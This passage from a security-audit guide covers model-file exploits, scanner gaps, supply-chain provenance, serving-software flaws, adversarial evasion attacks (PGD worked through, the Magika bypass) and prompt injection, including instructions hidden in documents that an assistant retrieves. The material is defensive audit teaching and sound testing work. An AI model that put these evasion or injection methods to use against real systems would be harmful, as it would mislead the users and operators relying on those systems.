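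Researchers then found other ways around the setting. OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025) describes a bypass of the first fix in which the attacker passes malicious arguments to Keras's own functions. A month later, OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) reported that Keras ignored safe mode for files in the older `.h5` format and gave no warning.

Two more flaws followed in 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) describes a layer that loads a second model in another format, so the attacker's code runs later, when someone uses the model. Red Hat's *Bug 2496942 (CVE-2026-12481)* (2026) describes a simple programming error in Keras 3.14.0, which skipped one check when safe mode had not been explicitly turned on or off. Some functions leave it unset by default. One of them, as Corgea points out, copies a model already in memory, so a search for the usual loading command would miss it.

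A useful audit record lists the library version, the file format and every place in the code that rebuilds a model, because writing only "safe mode enabled" does not establish much. Testers can also load a harmless model file that tries to create an empty text file, and check whether the text file appears. They should load an unfamiliar model for the first time on an isolated machine with no credentials or network connection.

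Old flaws can also remain in products that depend on the affected software. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, depends on PyTorch. In May 2026, more than a year after PyTorch's first fix for CVE-2025-32434, Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026050122* (2026) still listed the flaw among vLLM's vulnerabilities.

### What scanners detect and miss

A model scanner reads a file's instructions without running them. For a pickle file, it lists the functions the file would call and checks them against a list of dangerous or permitted functions. In an example from Promptfoo, which makes the scanner ModelAudit, the scanner reports a REDUCE instruction that calls the function for running operating-system commands. The scan takes less than a second, and the finding is convincing because a legitimate model does not need that function.

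Scanners are less effective against an attacker who knows how they work. A list of dangerous functions is never complete, because Python installations contain thousands of functions and some can run others indirectly. A list of permitted functions is stricter but raises false alarms on unusual models. The scanner also has to interpret the file exactly as the loader does. If it stops reading a damaged archive that PyTorch would still open, it misses any malicious code inside. JFrog found three previously unknown flaws in picklescan, a scanner that Microsoft and Hugging Face contributed to.

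Some attacks store malicious code in a model as text, which a scanner that looks for dangerous function calls could miss. Crighton and colleagues found that YOLOv7, an object-detection program, took a piece of text from inside a pretrained model and ran it as Python code.

A file can also exploit mistakes in the loader. Its header might give dimensions that are each acceptable but together imply an array far larger than the space reserved for it. Keys and Yuen's *AI Security at Scale* describes this problem in several programs that run models, where a file can load even though nobody has checked how its fields relate to one another. No pickle scanner can detect a backdoor in the weights, because the weights are only numbers.

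### Where the file came from

Provenance review establishes who made each component and whether the copy in use is the one they released. It usually starts with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes that changes if the file changes. The auditor computes the hash of the insurer's base model and compares it with the publisher's. The auditor should get the publisher's hash from a source other than the download page, because an attacker who can replace the file there can usually replace the hash beside it.

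The auditor also checks how the insurer's software requests the file. A request for the "latest" version may return a different file next month. Pinning the request to one exact revision, and ideally to its hash, prevents an upstream change from entering the product unnoticed.

Repository names can also be misleading. A download address usually consists of an account name and a model name. If the owner deletes or renames the account, the repository may let a stranger register the old name and upload a different model under it. Software that still requests the model by name will then fetch the stranger's file. A hash check or a private copy on the insurer's own servers would prevent this. Training data has the same weakness. Crighton and colleagues consider a dataset stored as a list of web addresses, where one domain expires and an attacker buys it.

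A digital signature adds evidence of origin to the integrity check that a hash provides. The publisher signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the key is really the publisher's and nobody has stolen it, a valid signature proves that the publisher approved exactly these bytes and that nobody has altered them since.

A valid signature does not prove that the model behaves well. A publisher can sign a model that contains a backdoor, knowingly or not, and can sign a pickle file that runs malicious code. The auditor should also test whether the insurer's software refuses a file with a missing or invalid signature.

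In the largest public review of this software, Korczynski and Korczynski, of the security firm Ada Logics, examined 25 popular open-source AI projects in late 2024 and early 2025. They found no signature, checksum or provenance verification in any of them. They also found that two projects fetched outside data for training or for a model's prompt without verifying it, which violated the projects' own threat models.

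The AI bill of materials that the insurer drew up during scoping records these details in one place. For the photo classifier, it should list the base model with its source, revision, format and hash; each batch of claim photographs used in training; the version of the training code; the software libraries; and the hash of the finished classifier. The insurer can then quickly look up which models depend on Keras 3.14.0 when someone reports a flaw in that version, or which classifiers were trained on a garage's photographs if those turn out to be fake.

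A bill of materials that the training software generates automatically is probably more reliable than a spreadsheet somebody fills in before the audit. An auditor can check the listed files against their hashes, but can't confirm from the weights that the list of training datasets is complete. For the hosted language model, the insurer may be able to record little more than the provider, model name and version.

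### The software around the model

Most of the known flaws in AI systems are in the software and hardware around the model. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* sorts AI-related CVEs by layer and assigns 51.4% of them to graphics processors, related hardware and their drivers. Machine-learning frameworks account for 26.7% and tools for language models for 20.4%. The categories overlap and the counts depend on where researchers look, so they don't measure risk directly, but they suggest that an audit limited to the model would miss many flaws.

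Data scientists usually experiment in notebooks, which are web pages where they can type code and run it on the server. Anyone who can open a notebook can therefore run code there, so the auditor checks who has access and with what permissions. Saved notebooks also tend to contain passwords and samples of real data.

Experiment trackers record each training run, and model registries store the finished models and mark which one is in production. The auditor checks who can change a record or replace a model. In one scenario described by Crighton and colleagues, an attacker takes over a tracker running on the training machine and alters the saved weights of the partly trained model. If the insurer's registry lets any employee relabel a model as the production version, an attacker with one employee's stolen password can replace the photo classifier.

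Training clusters attract attackers because they combine expensive computers with valuable data. Ray is open-source software that spreads a computing job over many machines. Its job interface accepted code without a password from anyone who could connect to it, because its developers expected owners to keep it on a closed network. Many owners left it open to the internet. In March 2024 researchers disclosed that attackers had been using exposed clusters for months, in a campaign the researchers named ShadowRay. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on the clusters and could reach passwords, access keys and company data.

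Ray's developers disputed that the missing password was a vulnerability, and some scanners didn't report it. An auditor could have found the problem by trying to connect from outside and submit a harmless job. The same test works for notebook servers, experiment trackers and model registries, many of which were also first built for a few trusted colleagues.

Inference servers run finished models and return their answers. A large model may need several processes or machines, which exchange messages through a library such as ZeroMQ. In code that Meta released for its Llama models, the receiving process accepted messages over the network and unpacked them with pickle. Anyone who could connect could send a malicious pickle and run code on the server (The Hacker News, 2025). Meta fixed this in October 2024.

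In November 2025 Oligo Security reported that the same pattern, which it called ShadowMQ, had spread to other inference servers, including vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied files between projects, sometimes line for line. Meta's fix didn't change the copies, and a scanner that compares the names and versions of installed packages wouldn't recognise them. Auditors can find such copies by searching the source code for the unsafe pattern.

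Programs that run models also contain older kinds of bugs, because developers write the fast parts in C++ and similar languages that let a program write outside the memory reserved for it. Trail of Bits' *2025 Year in Review* reports that a new employee found two such bugs, both remotely accessible, in NVIDIA's Triton inference server in their first month. In 2026, researchers at Cyera found ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers. eSecurity Planet's *DEF CON 34* lists the code that reads a model file's metadata among the parts they examined. In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, Cyera published its own patches for five of the flaws.

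The review by Korczynski and Korczynski suggests that much basic work remains. Of the 25 projects they reviewed, 20 used components with known vulnerabilities, and 5 had at least 100 of them. Nineteen ran no automated security analysis of their code, and 16 had no policy telling outsiders how to report a flaw. Twelve had no published vulnerabilities from the previous two years, but this may not mean they were secure, because the reviewers found no sign that anyone had done security work on them.

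The reviewers spent only four hours reading each project's code. For one project, they also used fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs to find crashes. This revealed nearly 50 bugs, at least 10 of them relevant to security.

### Inputs that cost too much

An attacker who can't break into a service may still be able to exhaust its resources. Some of these attacks are decades old. A zip bomb is a small compressed file that expands until it fills the disk, and an attacker could upload one to the insurer's page as easily as to any other website. A photograph of a few kilobytes can work similarly if its file specifies enormous dimensions.

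An attacker can make a language model do more computation by asking for long answers, because each extra token (a word or piece of a word) takes more. Suppose the policy assistant allows each user 60 requests a minute and a normal answer is 200 tokens long. At that limit, a user getting normal answers uses 12,000 tokens a minute, while one asking for 8,000-token answers uses 480,000, or 40 times as much. Agents make this worse because one message may start a long series of searches and model calls.

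The serving software can also have code paths that use a lot of resources. The May 2026 bulletin on vLLM lists a resource-exhaustion flaw, CVE-2025-29770. Users could ask for answers in a particular structured format, and the server saved a file for each new format. An attacker could fill the disk by sending many very short requests, each for a slightly different format.

To test for this, the testers measure the time, memory and money that a normal request uses, then look for inputs that use much more. They send these inputs at a realistic rate and measure how long other users wait. The insurer can reasonably limit file sizes, the dimensions of images after unpacking, the length of answers, the number of steps an agent may take and the total computation each account may use. The testers should check that each limit stops the work in progress, because a timeout can show the user an error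 while the model keeps writing and using resources.

### A code audit in full: YOLOv7

In 2023, Trail of Bits audited YOLOv7, which finds objects in images and video quickly enough for uses such as self-driving cars. Crighton and colleagues divided the work into two parts, each taking two engineer-weeks. Two consultants first drew up a threat model, listing the kinds of files the system reads, the people who might tamper with them and the harm that could follow. Two others then reviewed the source code with automated tools and by hand, concentrating on the parts the threat model had identified.

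They reported twelve security findings: five of high severity, two medium, four low and one informational. The table separates ordinary programming mistakes from flaws that depend on how people build and share models.

| Finding | Severity | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system commands assembled from text that an attacker might control (two findings) | High | Ordinary |
| Text in a configuration file that the program runs as code | High | Ordinary |
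| Models saved and loaded as pickles | High | Machine learning |
| Pretrained models that can carry a malicious configuration | High | Machine learning |
| Malformed images that crash the code for the inference server | Medium | Ordinary |
| An exported model that can behave differently from the original | Medium | Machine learning |
| Documentation that links to training images over an unencrypted connection | Low | Ordinary |
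| A weak check of whether a video link leads to YouTube | Low | Ordinary |
| Downloading and unpacking archives from any address | Low | Ordinary |
| A crash when an exported model receives an image of invalid size | Low | Ordinary |
| No automated tests of the code | Informational | Ordinary |

By this count, nine of the twelve are ordinary, but their consequences may still be specific to machine learning. For instance, someone who intercepts the unencrypted download can change what the model learns.

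The most unusual finding concerns how YOLOv7 exported models for deployment. It used a PyTorch feature that runs the model once on an example and records the operations. If the model can take different paths for different inputs, the recording contains only the path that the example took. The deployed model may then give different answers from the one the developers tested, and an attacker could design a model that misbehaves only after export. The insurer's testers should therefore test the exported classifier, which is the version customers use.

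The auditors rated all five high-severity findings as difficult to exploit, mainly because an attacker would first have to get a malicious file or setting to the victim. How difficult that is depends on how the software is used. Crighton and colleagues suggest one scenario in which a company offers YOLOv7 as a paid cloud service, and a customer might be able to take over the server by supplying the malicious setting directly.

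Trail of Bits' *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* (2023) concluded that the YOLOv7 code was unsuitable for security-critical applications or ones that need high availability. The review also produced twelve recommendations about code quality. The auditors didn't test whether altered images could fool a trained YOLOv7 model, so their findings cover the code but not the reliability of the model's detections.

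### A comparable audit from 2026

Trail of Bits carried out a larger audit in January and February 2026, commissioned by the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which arranges audits of free software. The audit covered ExecuTorch, which runs PyTorch models on phones and other small devices and does not use pickle for its main model format. *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment* (Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren, 2026) reports that three consultants spent nine engineer-weeks on the work and found 42 flaws: 8 high, 14 medium, 19 low and 1 of undetermined severity. They classed 32 as failures to validate data properly, mostly data from model files.

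A file that contains only data can still be dangerous, as one high-severity flaw in ExecuTorch shows. A model file states the dimensions of each array, and ExecuTorch multiplied them to find the number of elements. The auditors chose dimensions of 2²¹, 2²¹ and 2²⁰, which give 2⁶² elements. At four bytes per element, the array needs 2⁶⁴ bytes. The largest size the program could store was 2⁶⁴ − 1, so the result wrapped round to zero, as a car's odometer does after its highest reading.

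The program then checked whether an array of zero bytes would fit in the reserved memory, and it did. A later step used the correct element count and wrote far beyond the 64 bytes that the file had reserved. The auditors crashed the program with a test file, and they think an attacker who chose the overwritten values carefully might be able to run code on the device.

Fuzzing contributed to 23 of the 42 findings. Semgrep, one of the automated tools, found nothing with standard rule sets. The auditors then wrote five rules based on mistakes they had already seen, and these found 26 more variants. An audit report that lists only the names of its tools therefore omits the rules, which can greatly affect what a tool finds.

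By the final report in June 2026, ExecuTorch's developers had resolved 37 findings and partly resolved 3, including one of high severity. Two low-severity findings remained unresolved, and both let a malicious model file exhaust the device's resources. The auditors had not examined several of the hardware-specific components or the Android and iOS layers. The number of flaws they found convinced Cygan and colleagues that more high-severity ones remained, and they advised developers who use ExecuTorch not to load models from untrusted sources until its validation had improved significantly.

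## Testing predictive models with inputs built to cause errors

The auditors of YOLOv7 and ExecuTorch looked for flaws in code, but a classifier running on sound code can still fail when an attacker alters its input. This attack is called evasion, and researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. An evasion test has to show that such inputs exist and that an attacker from the threat model could find and submit one.

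### How an attack finds the input

A classifier computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. Its developers train it by adjusting its weights to lower the loss, a measure of error that is low when the right label scores highest and high when a wrong one does. An evasion attack raises the loss by changing the input, without changing the weights.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the most common method, projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss. It repeats this step:

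xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · sign( ∇L(xᵢ, y) ) )

- xᵢ is the input after i steps, written as a list of numbers. For a photograph, these are the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel.
- y is the correct label, and L(xᵢ, y) is the loss.
- ∇L(xᵢ, y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It has one entry for each number in the input, which gives how fast the loss rises as that number increases.
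- sign replaces each entry with +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative.
- α is the step size.
- Proj, the projection, pulls back any number that has moved further than a limit, ε, from its original value.

The limit keeps the altered input close to the original. Here it applies to the largest change in any single number (the L∞ norm). Testers can instead limit the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the L2 norm) or how many numbers change (L0).

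A toy classifier takes three brightness values from a photograph of a car, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each between 0 and 1. It computes the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ + 0.1 and reports damage if s is above zero. A photograph of an undamaged car has the values 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40. The score is 1.00 − 1.80 + 0.40 + 0.10 = −0.30, so the classifier correctly reports no damage.

A common loss for this case is ln(1 + eˢ), which rises with the score. Its gradient is the coefficients 2, −3 and 1, each multiplied by the same positive number (about 0.43 at the start). The signs are therefore +1, −1 and +1, so the attack brightens the first and third values and darkens the second. With α = 0.04 and ε = 0.10, the attack proceeds as follows.

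| Step | Values | Score | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.60, 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.55 | No damage |
| 1 | 0.54, 0.56, 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.66 | No damage |
| 2 | 0.58, 0.52, 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.79 | Damage |
| 3 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.85 | Damage |

The third step would have moved each value 0.12 from where it started, so the projection pulled them back to 0.10.

Real photographs contain far more numbers, and small changes add up across them. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If a linear classifier gave them all equal weight, this attack would move the score about 390 times as far as typical random noise of the same size, because random changes mostly cancel out. A model that withstands random noise can therefore still be easy to fool with this attack.

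A neural network's gradient changes with the input, so the attack must recompute it at every step and can get stuck. Testers therefore take many small steps, perhaps a thousand, and restart from several random points within the limit.

### OWASP's procedure, applied to the photo classifier

OWASP puts the work in a fixed order. The testers first decide which altered inputs an attacker could really produce and get past any checks. An attacker has little control over individual pixels if the picture comes straight from a low-resolution camera, but the insurer's policyholders upload files, so they can set every pixel exactly. The website may then shrink and compress the photograph, which can erase fine changes, so the testers should submit their files through the real upload page.

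The testers also need a limit on how much they change each image. Researchers often use ε = 8/255, which lets each colour value move by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 and is hard to see. But if nobody looks at the photographs in small claims, a fraudster has no reason to keep the changes invisible, and a limit based on what people can see will understate the risk. The testers should also try larger changes confined to a small area, such as a sticker on a door, because OWASP calls for both diffuse and localised searches.

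The testers next run the perfect-knowledge search, which uses the model's weights. For an undamaged car, they only need to raise the loss, because every wrong label (minor, moderate or severe) indicates damage that isn't there. Turning "minor" into "severe" takes a targeted attack, which alters the input to produce one chosen label. The insurer's failure rule covers only undamaged cars, so the insurer should probably add a rule for inflated damage. OWASP also calls for testing with inputs that belong to no class, such as a photograph of a garden wall, which the classifier might label "severe".

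OWASP allows testers to skip this search if an attacker could not get the model's weights, but the insurer's testers have the weights and can run the search with little effort.

In the query-only search, the testers see only the classifier's outputs. Square Attack, a standard method, changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to an error. A policyholder who learns only whether the claim succeeded gets little information from each try and has to file a claim each time. The testers should check whether anyone at the insurer would notice hundreds of nearly identical photographs.

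A transfer attack avoids those queries. The attacker builds adversarial examples against a substitute model and then submits them to the real one. In OWASP's example, a service estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The testers find nothing harmful by querying it, so they train their own model on a database of horse pictures and run PGD on that model. One of the resulting images causes an unacceptable error in the real service, so the service fails the test.

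The insurer is more exposed than the horse service, because its classifier began as a public model. An attacker can download the same model and train it further on pictures of damaged cars from the internet. (Copying the classifier through its own answers is another route to a substitute.)

The last step is to try heuristic changes, which rely on knowledge of the task instead of an algorithm. OWASP suggests checking whether a red balloon on a pavement is classified as a stop sign. For cars, the testers might try mud, reflections, hard shadows and tight cropping. Given Microsoft's experience, a team with little time could reasonably start with this step.

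The testers stop searching when they have spent as much effort as the attacker plausibly would. In the horse example, that is several days of a machine-learning expert's time. Someone hoping for a single €500 payment might give up after an afternoon, but a gang that can reuse one method on a hundred claims could find weeks of work worthwhile.

The system fails if testers find one feasible input with unacceptable consequences, and OWASP lets them skip the remaining searches at that point. The insurer may still want those searches done, to learn which attackers it has to worry about. After a repair, the testers repeat the procedure and check that the system still labels unmanipulated photographs correctly.

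### Why weak attacks make a model look safe

Testers summarise the results of these attacks as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still labels correctly when they attack each one within the limit. A better attack can only lower this figure, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, and a careless attack overstates the model's robustness.

The most common cause is a masked gradient. For example, a developer might add a step that rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to follow. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them with other methods.

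In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partially, with fairly simple changes to the attack. For a step like rounding, they ran the model normally but computed the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced that step. For defences that alter the input at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

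They also listed signs that a gradient may be masked:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- Attacks without access to the weights do better than attacks with it.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit at all.

The last check is easy to run on the photo classifier. With no limit, an attacker can replace the whole picture, so an attack that still fails on some photographs is a poor attack. Passing all five checks is not enough, though. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list misses some cases of gradient obfuscation, although researchers had begun to treat it as sufficient.

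The next remedy was the adaptive attack, which the tester designs for a specific defence. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with such a test. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen of these defences from leading conferences and broke all of them. Many of the developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had chosen a loss that did not reliably measure the attack's success, so the model could still correctly label an input that maximised it.

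Most of the successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced, but no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that testers cannot automate adaptive attacks.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, automated as much of the testing as they could. Their AutoAttack runs two versions of PGD, a third gradient attack and Square Attack, and counts an input as robust only if all four fail. It has no settings, so a developer can't weaken the test by choosing them badly. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, reports that when Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published models, robust accuracy fell in all but one case, often by more than ten points.

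Talluri also cites recent work on diffusion purification, a defence that uses an image-generating model to clean each input before classification. The defence looked strong until other researchers computed its gradients correctly and sampled its randomness properly.

### The main tools

Testers rarely write these attacks from scratch. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), from IBM Research, handles images, text, audio, video and tables. It works with most machine-learning libraries and also includes attacks that copy models or expose training data. Foolbox, a smaller library written largely by academics, covers evasion attacks on image models. OWASP rates Foolbox as better suited to research than to large deployments.

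Both tools offer attacks that researchers have already published, so a clean result doesn't show that the model resists newer ones. Neither tool adapts its attacks to an unfamiliar defence or determines which inputs are feasible. The insurer's testers also have to add the website's resizing and compression themselves so that they test the system customers use.

Testers can check their set-up by attacking a model whose robust accuracy (its accuracy under attack) is already published. RobustBench, a public benchmark, offers more than 80 robust models for download. If the testers measure a much higher robust accuracy than the published figure for one of these models, they have probably configured the attack wrongly.

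### How robust the best models are

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It accepts only certain kinds of model, because a fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to unusual defences. It also accepts adaptive attacks that lower a published score. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the most robust model in each category as of July 2026.

| Test images | Limit on changes | Correct without attack | Correct under AutoAttack |
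|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in total (L2) | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes) | 8/255 per value | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 4/255 per value | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. Small differences between scores mean little because scores depend on the exact test. For example, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks and used a quarter of the CIFAR images, and its scores were about half a point higher than RobustBench's.

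Most of these models' robustness comes from adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and train the model to label them correctly. This lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. On ImageNet, Bunzel found that robust models scored 8.5 points lower on unaltered photographs than ordinary models of the same design. An insurer that adopts the technique should expect its model to mislabel a larger share of honest claims.

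Protection against one kind of change to an input may not extend to others. Talluri found that leading models' robustness to the worst kind of change was 23.5 points lower than their average robustness across several kinds.

The insurer's rule allows one successful alteration in a hundred. The best CIFAR-10 model misclassifies about one picture in four under attack and about one in sixteen without an attack. Classifying car photographs is a different task, but the insurer should expect its classifier to fail a perfect-knowledge test and plan for controls outside the model.

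A certified guarantee proves that no change within a stated limit alters the label, which AutoAttack cannot do. The toy classifier has such a guarantee because a change of at most ε per value can move its score by at most ε × (2 + 3 + 1). No attack, including any not yet invented, can lift the score from −0.30 to above zero unless ε exceeds 0.05.

Robustness is much harder to prove for large neural networks. In randomised smoothing, the system adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The system can provably withstand larger changes to the input when the majority is larger. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the winning label's share of the votes is p, the label stays the same for any change with an L2 size below σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Because the system estimates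 p from a sample, the guarantee has a small, stated chance of error.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the distance is about 0.58. If a change of that size is spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 image, each number changes by less than half a brightness level. The guarantee does not cover a rotated picture or a sticker if the total change exceeds the distance. The software that checks such proofs can also be wrong. Talluri cites a project that found bugs in three established verifiers for neural networks.

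### A test on Gmail's malware filter

Almost any combination of pixel values is a valid image, but other kinds of input have to keep working after the attacker changes them. A malicious program that fools the detector but no longer runs is useless to the attacker.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested Gmail's malware detection with Google's permission. Running every malware scanner on every attachment would be too slow, so Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify a file's type and then sends the file to the scanner for that type. The researchers tried to make Magika misidentify files so that Gmail would send them to the wrong scanner. Google had published Magika with the same weights it used in Gmail, so anyone could have run a perfect-knowledge attack.

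Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. The attack uses the gradient to find the bytes that most affect Magika's output, tries replacement values, keeps the most effective one and repeats. The researchers first tested the attack without requiring the altered files to still work. On 1,130 files of 113 types, changing five bytes was enough to fool Magika 90% of the time.

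A later test changed only parts of a file that don't affect how it works, such as comments in a PDF or file names inside a ZIP archive. Across seven common formats, the attack needed 13 bytes to succeed 90% of the time, and with more bytes it always succeeded.

Those percentages describe Magika alone. The only evidence about Gmail as a whole is one demonstration with a malicious PDF. Gmail sends any file whose name ends in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner whatever Magika concludes, so the researchers removed the ending. They also chose a sample that popular antivirus programs did not detect, and altered it to get past older file-type checks. Gmail delivered the file to their second account, and it still opened as a PDF on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. On other systems, the victim might have had to restore the ending first. An audit report should state a model's error rate separately from the result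 of a demonstration like this one.

Fixing Magika took several attempts. Retraining it from a different random start cut the success rate of ten-byte changes from about 90% to 35%, but an attacker who trained several substitute models could reverse most of that drop. Adversarial training against ten-byte changes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%.

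The researchers settled on scrambling each input with one round of the AES cipher, using a secret key, before passing it to the model. An attacker who had trained 512 substitute models then needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google put this version into Gmail. The defense depends on the key staying secret. Nasr and colleagues found that direct attacks on the deployed model still work better than attacks through substitutes.

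### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Google's own researchers carried out that attack, and similar attacks by criminals are hard to find. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. Their phishing study, which Microsoft's red team cites, began with some 9,000 samples from July 2022 that a commercial detector could not classify with confidence. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data.

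Some researchers argue that attackers choose the method that takes the least effort, and that their own field measures effort badly. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Counting queries leaves out the hours of work, which may matter more to a criminal.

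Some systems also limit what an attacker can learn or change. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers models that monitor network traffic for intruders. An outsider doesn't have such a model's weights and can't easily query it. The measurements the model uses also constrain one another, so an attacker can't change them freely.

The lack of incidents is weaker evidence than it looks, because a victim who finds an altered file may be unable to tell how the attacker chose the changes. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove the claim in their paper's title. In Gmail's case, changing a few bytes probably took less work than disguising malware from a specialised scanner usually does.

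Defenders of worst-case testing argue more generally that one worst-case test can replace many tests that take less effort. They reason that an attacker with the model's weights can submit any input that an attacker without them can. If the attacker with the weights cannot fool the model within a given limit, nobody else can within that limit, whatever method they use.

That argument is sound for a certified guarantee. For an ordinary test, it holds only as far as the search was thorough, and the history of broken defences is a reason for caution. It also does not cover changes outside the limit, where most of the easy attacks are. A phisher who stretches a logo changes pixels by far more than 8/255, so a model with excellent robust accuracy may still miss the page. Testers therefore need heuristic search as well as gradients.

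The easiest way to defraud the insurer would be to draw a dent with photo-editing software or send a picture of somebody else's damaged car. Either takes minutes and doesn't involve attacking the classifier. Because the classifier labels the picture correctly, an evasion test detects no error and adversarial training doesn't help.

The insurer could accept only photographs taken in its own app and compare the number plate with the contract. NIST's draft outline of security controls for predictive AI (2026) includes restricting inputs to trusted sources. The app would also make gradient attacks harder, since the attacker would have to alter the car or the scene instead of the pixels. The testers should then try to submit a stored file through a modified copy of the app.

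## Testing for prompt injection in language-model applications

A fraudster has to run an algorithm or doctor a picture to fool the insurer's photo classifier, but may be able to mislead the policy assistant with one well-chosen sentence, if they can place it where the assistant will read it.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The assistant's instructions, the retrieved passages and the policyholder's question all reach the model as one text. Developers usually put markers between these parts, and providers train their models to give the assistant's instructions more weight. But the markers are ordinary tokens, and they only make the model less likely to follow an instruction in a retrieved passage.

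SQL injection resembles prompt injection, but programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the user's text. The database parses the command before filling in the placeholder, so the text can't change the command's structure.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the centre's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. Executing instructions and storing data are different operations in a database, but a language model only predicts the next token. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix.

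David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component with high privileges that somebody with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary one, but a language model remains confusable, so its owner has to limit what it can do. One simple rule is to reduce the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. If the remaining risk is too high, the application may be a poor use for a language model.

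Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, find the SQL comparison more useful. They point out that developers solved SQL injection by fixing the structure of the query, not by recognising hostile queries. Since nobody can fix the structure inside a language model, they want ordinary software around the model to enforce it. In practice this is close to David C's advice. An auditor can't close a prompt injection finding by checking for one coding pattern, as they could for SQL injection, and instead has to measure how hard the attack is and what it could achieve.

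### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

A policyholder who claims to be a claims handler and asks for the internal manual is attempting direct injection. In indirect injection, the attacker may never use the assistant. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to make a recruiter's model approve it. At the insurer, an employee with editing rights could hide text in a policy document. A policyholder who asked an innocent question would then get an answer the employee had shaped.

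A jailbreak is an attempt to get past the limits that a developer trained into a model, for example to obtain instructions for making a weapon. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which a third party works against the user. Direct injection fits neither description well, and many writers use the terms loosely, so an audit report should identify who the attacker was and who was harmed.

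The insurer can do little about jailbreaks except add filters or change provider. OWASP asks testers to consider how easily users could find the same dangerous content elsewhere, and a policyholder probably has easier sources than an insurance chatbot. An injection could expose another customer's contract, so the testers should spend most of their time on injections.

### Building the test

OWASP's procedure starts with a collection of published attacks from a public repository or a testing tool. The testers check that it covers the main strategies, such as overriding the instructions, confusing the model about who is speaking, and encoding a request so that a filter misses it. They set aside attacks whose success the owner would accept, which for the insurer may include getting the assistant to write a rude poem.

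Published attacks rarely target the harms a particular owner fears, so the testers next adapt them. OWASP gives the example of an attacker getting a car dealer's chatbot to quote a price. For the insurer, a similar harm would be the assistant promising cover for flood damage that the contract excludes. The testers would also try to extract the invented policyholders' details and perhaps, from the internal manual, the claim size below which handlers should skip an inspection.

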